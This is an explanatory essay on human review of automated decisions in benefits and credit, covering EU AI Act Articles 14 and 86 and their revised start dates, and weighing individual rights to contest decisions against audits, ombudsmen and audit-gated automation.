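*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting how many cases each reviewer gets in a given period. Software can handle low-risk actions that are easy to undo, while people review those that are irreversible, unusual or likely to do serious harm. A benefits agency that followed this advice might let software renew a payment but require an official's approval to stop one.

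An agency that tests its reviewers with past cases needs to know the right answers. The same report suggests first having people re-examine those cases, with as much time as they need. It also recommends leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that they keep the skills to check the software.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk, including software that assesses creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware that they may rely on them too much, override their output and stop them. The article does not require a person to check every decision, and it sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee.

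Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of most kinds of high-risk system to make a decision that significantly harms them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. As agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes, the article applies even when a human makes the final decision, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR. But it doesn't include a right to have the decision reviewed, so anyone who wants a review must rely on another law.

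Both articles were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, the human oversight requirement will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone systems include credit assessment.

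The right to an explanation, in Article 86 of the EU AI Act, was not postponed. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that the Act's remaining provisions began to apply on August 2, 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify stand-alone systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether someone refused a loan today can demand an explanation.

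### The case for an individual right to contest

Researchers disagree about how much protection should depend on individual appeals. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) observe that American proposals for regulating AI concentrated on system-wide measures, such as audits and assessments before use. Drawing on the American tradition of due process, they argue for adding an individual right to contest decisions.

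Kaminski and Urban classify possible versions of this right by whether the law sets precise rules for the procedure or only a general standard, and by whether it guarantees just a procedure or also substantive rights. One existing system they examine is the American law on disputed credit card charges. A customer who disputes a charge in time can withhold the amount while the card company investigates, and the company must finish within 90 days. This shows that private companies can handle large numbers of individual disputes when the law specifies the procedure.

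Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that people also need evidence. In a collection of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases where they had at least some access to evidence about the system, but in only 1 of the 11 where they had none. Stewart warns that these figures don't show that access caused the success. People with strong cases may have found it easier to get both a lawyer and the evidence, and the collection leaves out cases that never reached a court or regulator.

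### The case for audits and limits on use

*Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) reports critics' objection that a right to contest leaves the work to the person harmed. Psyche adds that people with money and education are more likely to appeal, so most uncorrected errors may fall on everyone else.

The essay also argues that appeals can increase the total number of errors. Suppose 500 of 10,000 exam grades are too low. Fifty of those students appeal, and reviewers correct 40 grades. But 400 students with accurate grades also appeal, and reviewers wrongly raise 60 of them. That leaves 520 wrong grades. The essay therefore argues for mandatory audits or an ombudsman instead, to check how often a system is wrong and who is affected by its errors.

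The essay bases part of its case on research, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which found that adding human judgement to a statistical prediction usually made it less accurate. This gives good reason to doubt a reviewer who second-guesses a predicted exam grade. It matters less when an appeal supplies a fact the software lacked, such as who took out the car loan in the file.

An audit cannot replace appeals for a person who needs a correction now. If an agency samples 2,000 of its million decisions, a wrongly refused claimant has a 1 in 500 chance of being in the sample. Audits also achieve little if managers ignore the results, as Robodebt's managers ignored the tribunal's rulings.

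*Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for groups to have a right to contest AI systems. A claimants' organisation with such a right could challenge a faulty rule even if none of the people harmed had noticed. Lyons and colleagues describe a proposal by Marco Almada to include a representative sample of the people affected in the design process. This could prevent some errors before a system goes into use, which should reduce the need for appeals later.

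An audit has more force if software must pass it before making decisions alone. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation* (2026) proposes such a framework for fraud detection. It groups cases by the score the software gives them and allows automation only in groups where recent random audits provide enough support. Human analysts decide the rest.

A benefits agency could require 95% confidence that its software is wrong in fewer than 2% of cases within a range of scores. It would have that confidence if it checked 150 random cases in the range and found no errors. At 150 cases each, 2,000 reviews would cover 13 ranges. But even software that was wrong in only 1% of cases would pass this test just 22% of the time. The agency would often need larger samples, and its caseworkers would go on deciding claims in that range until it had them.
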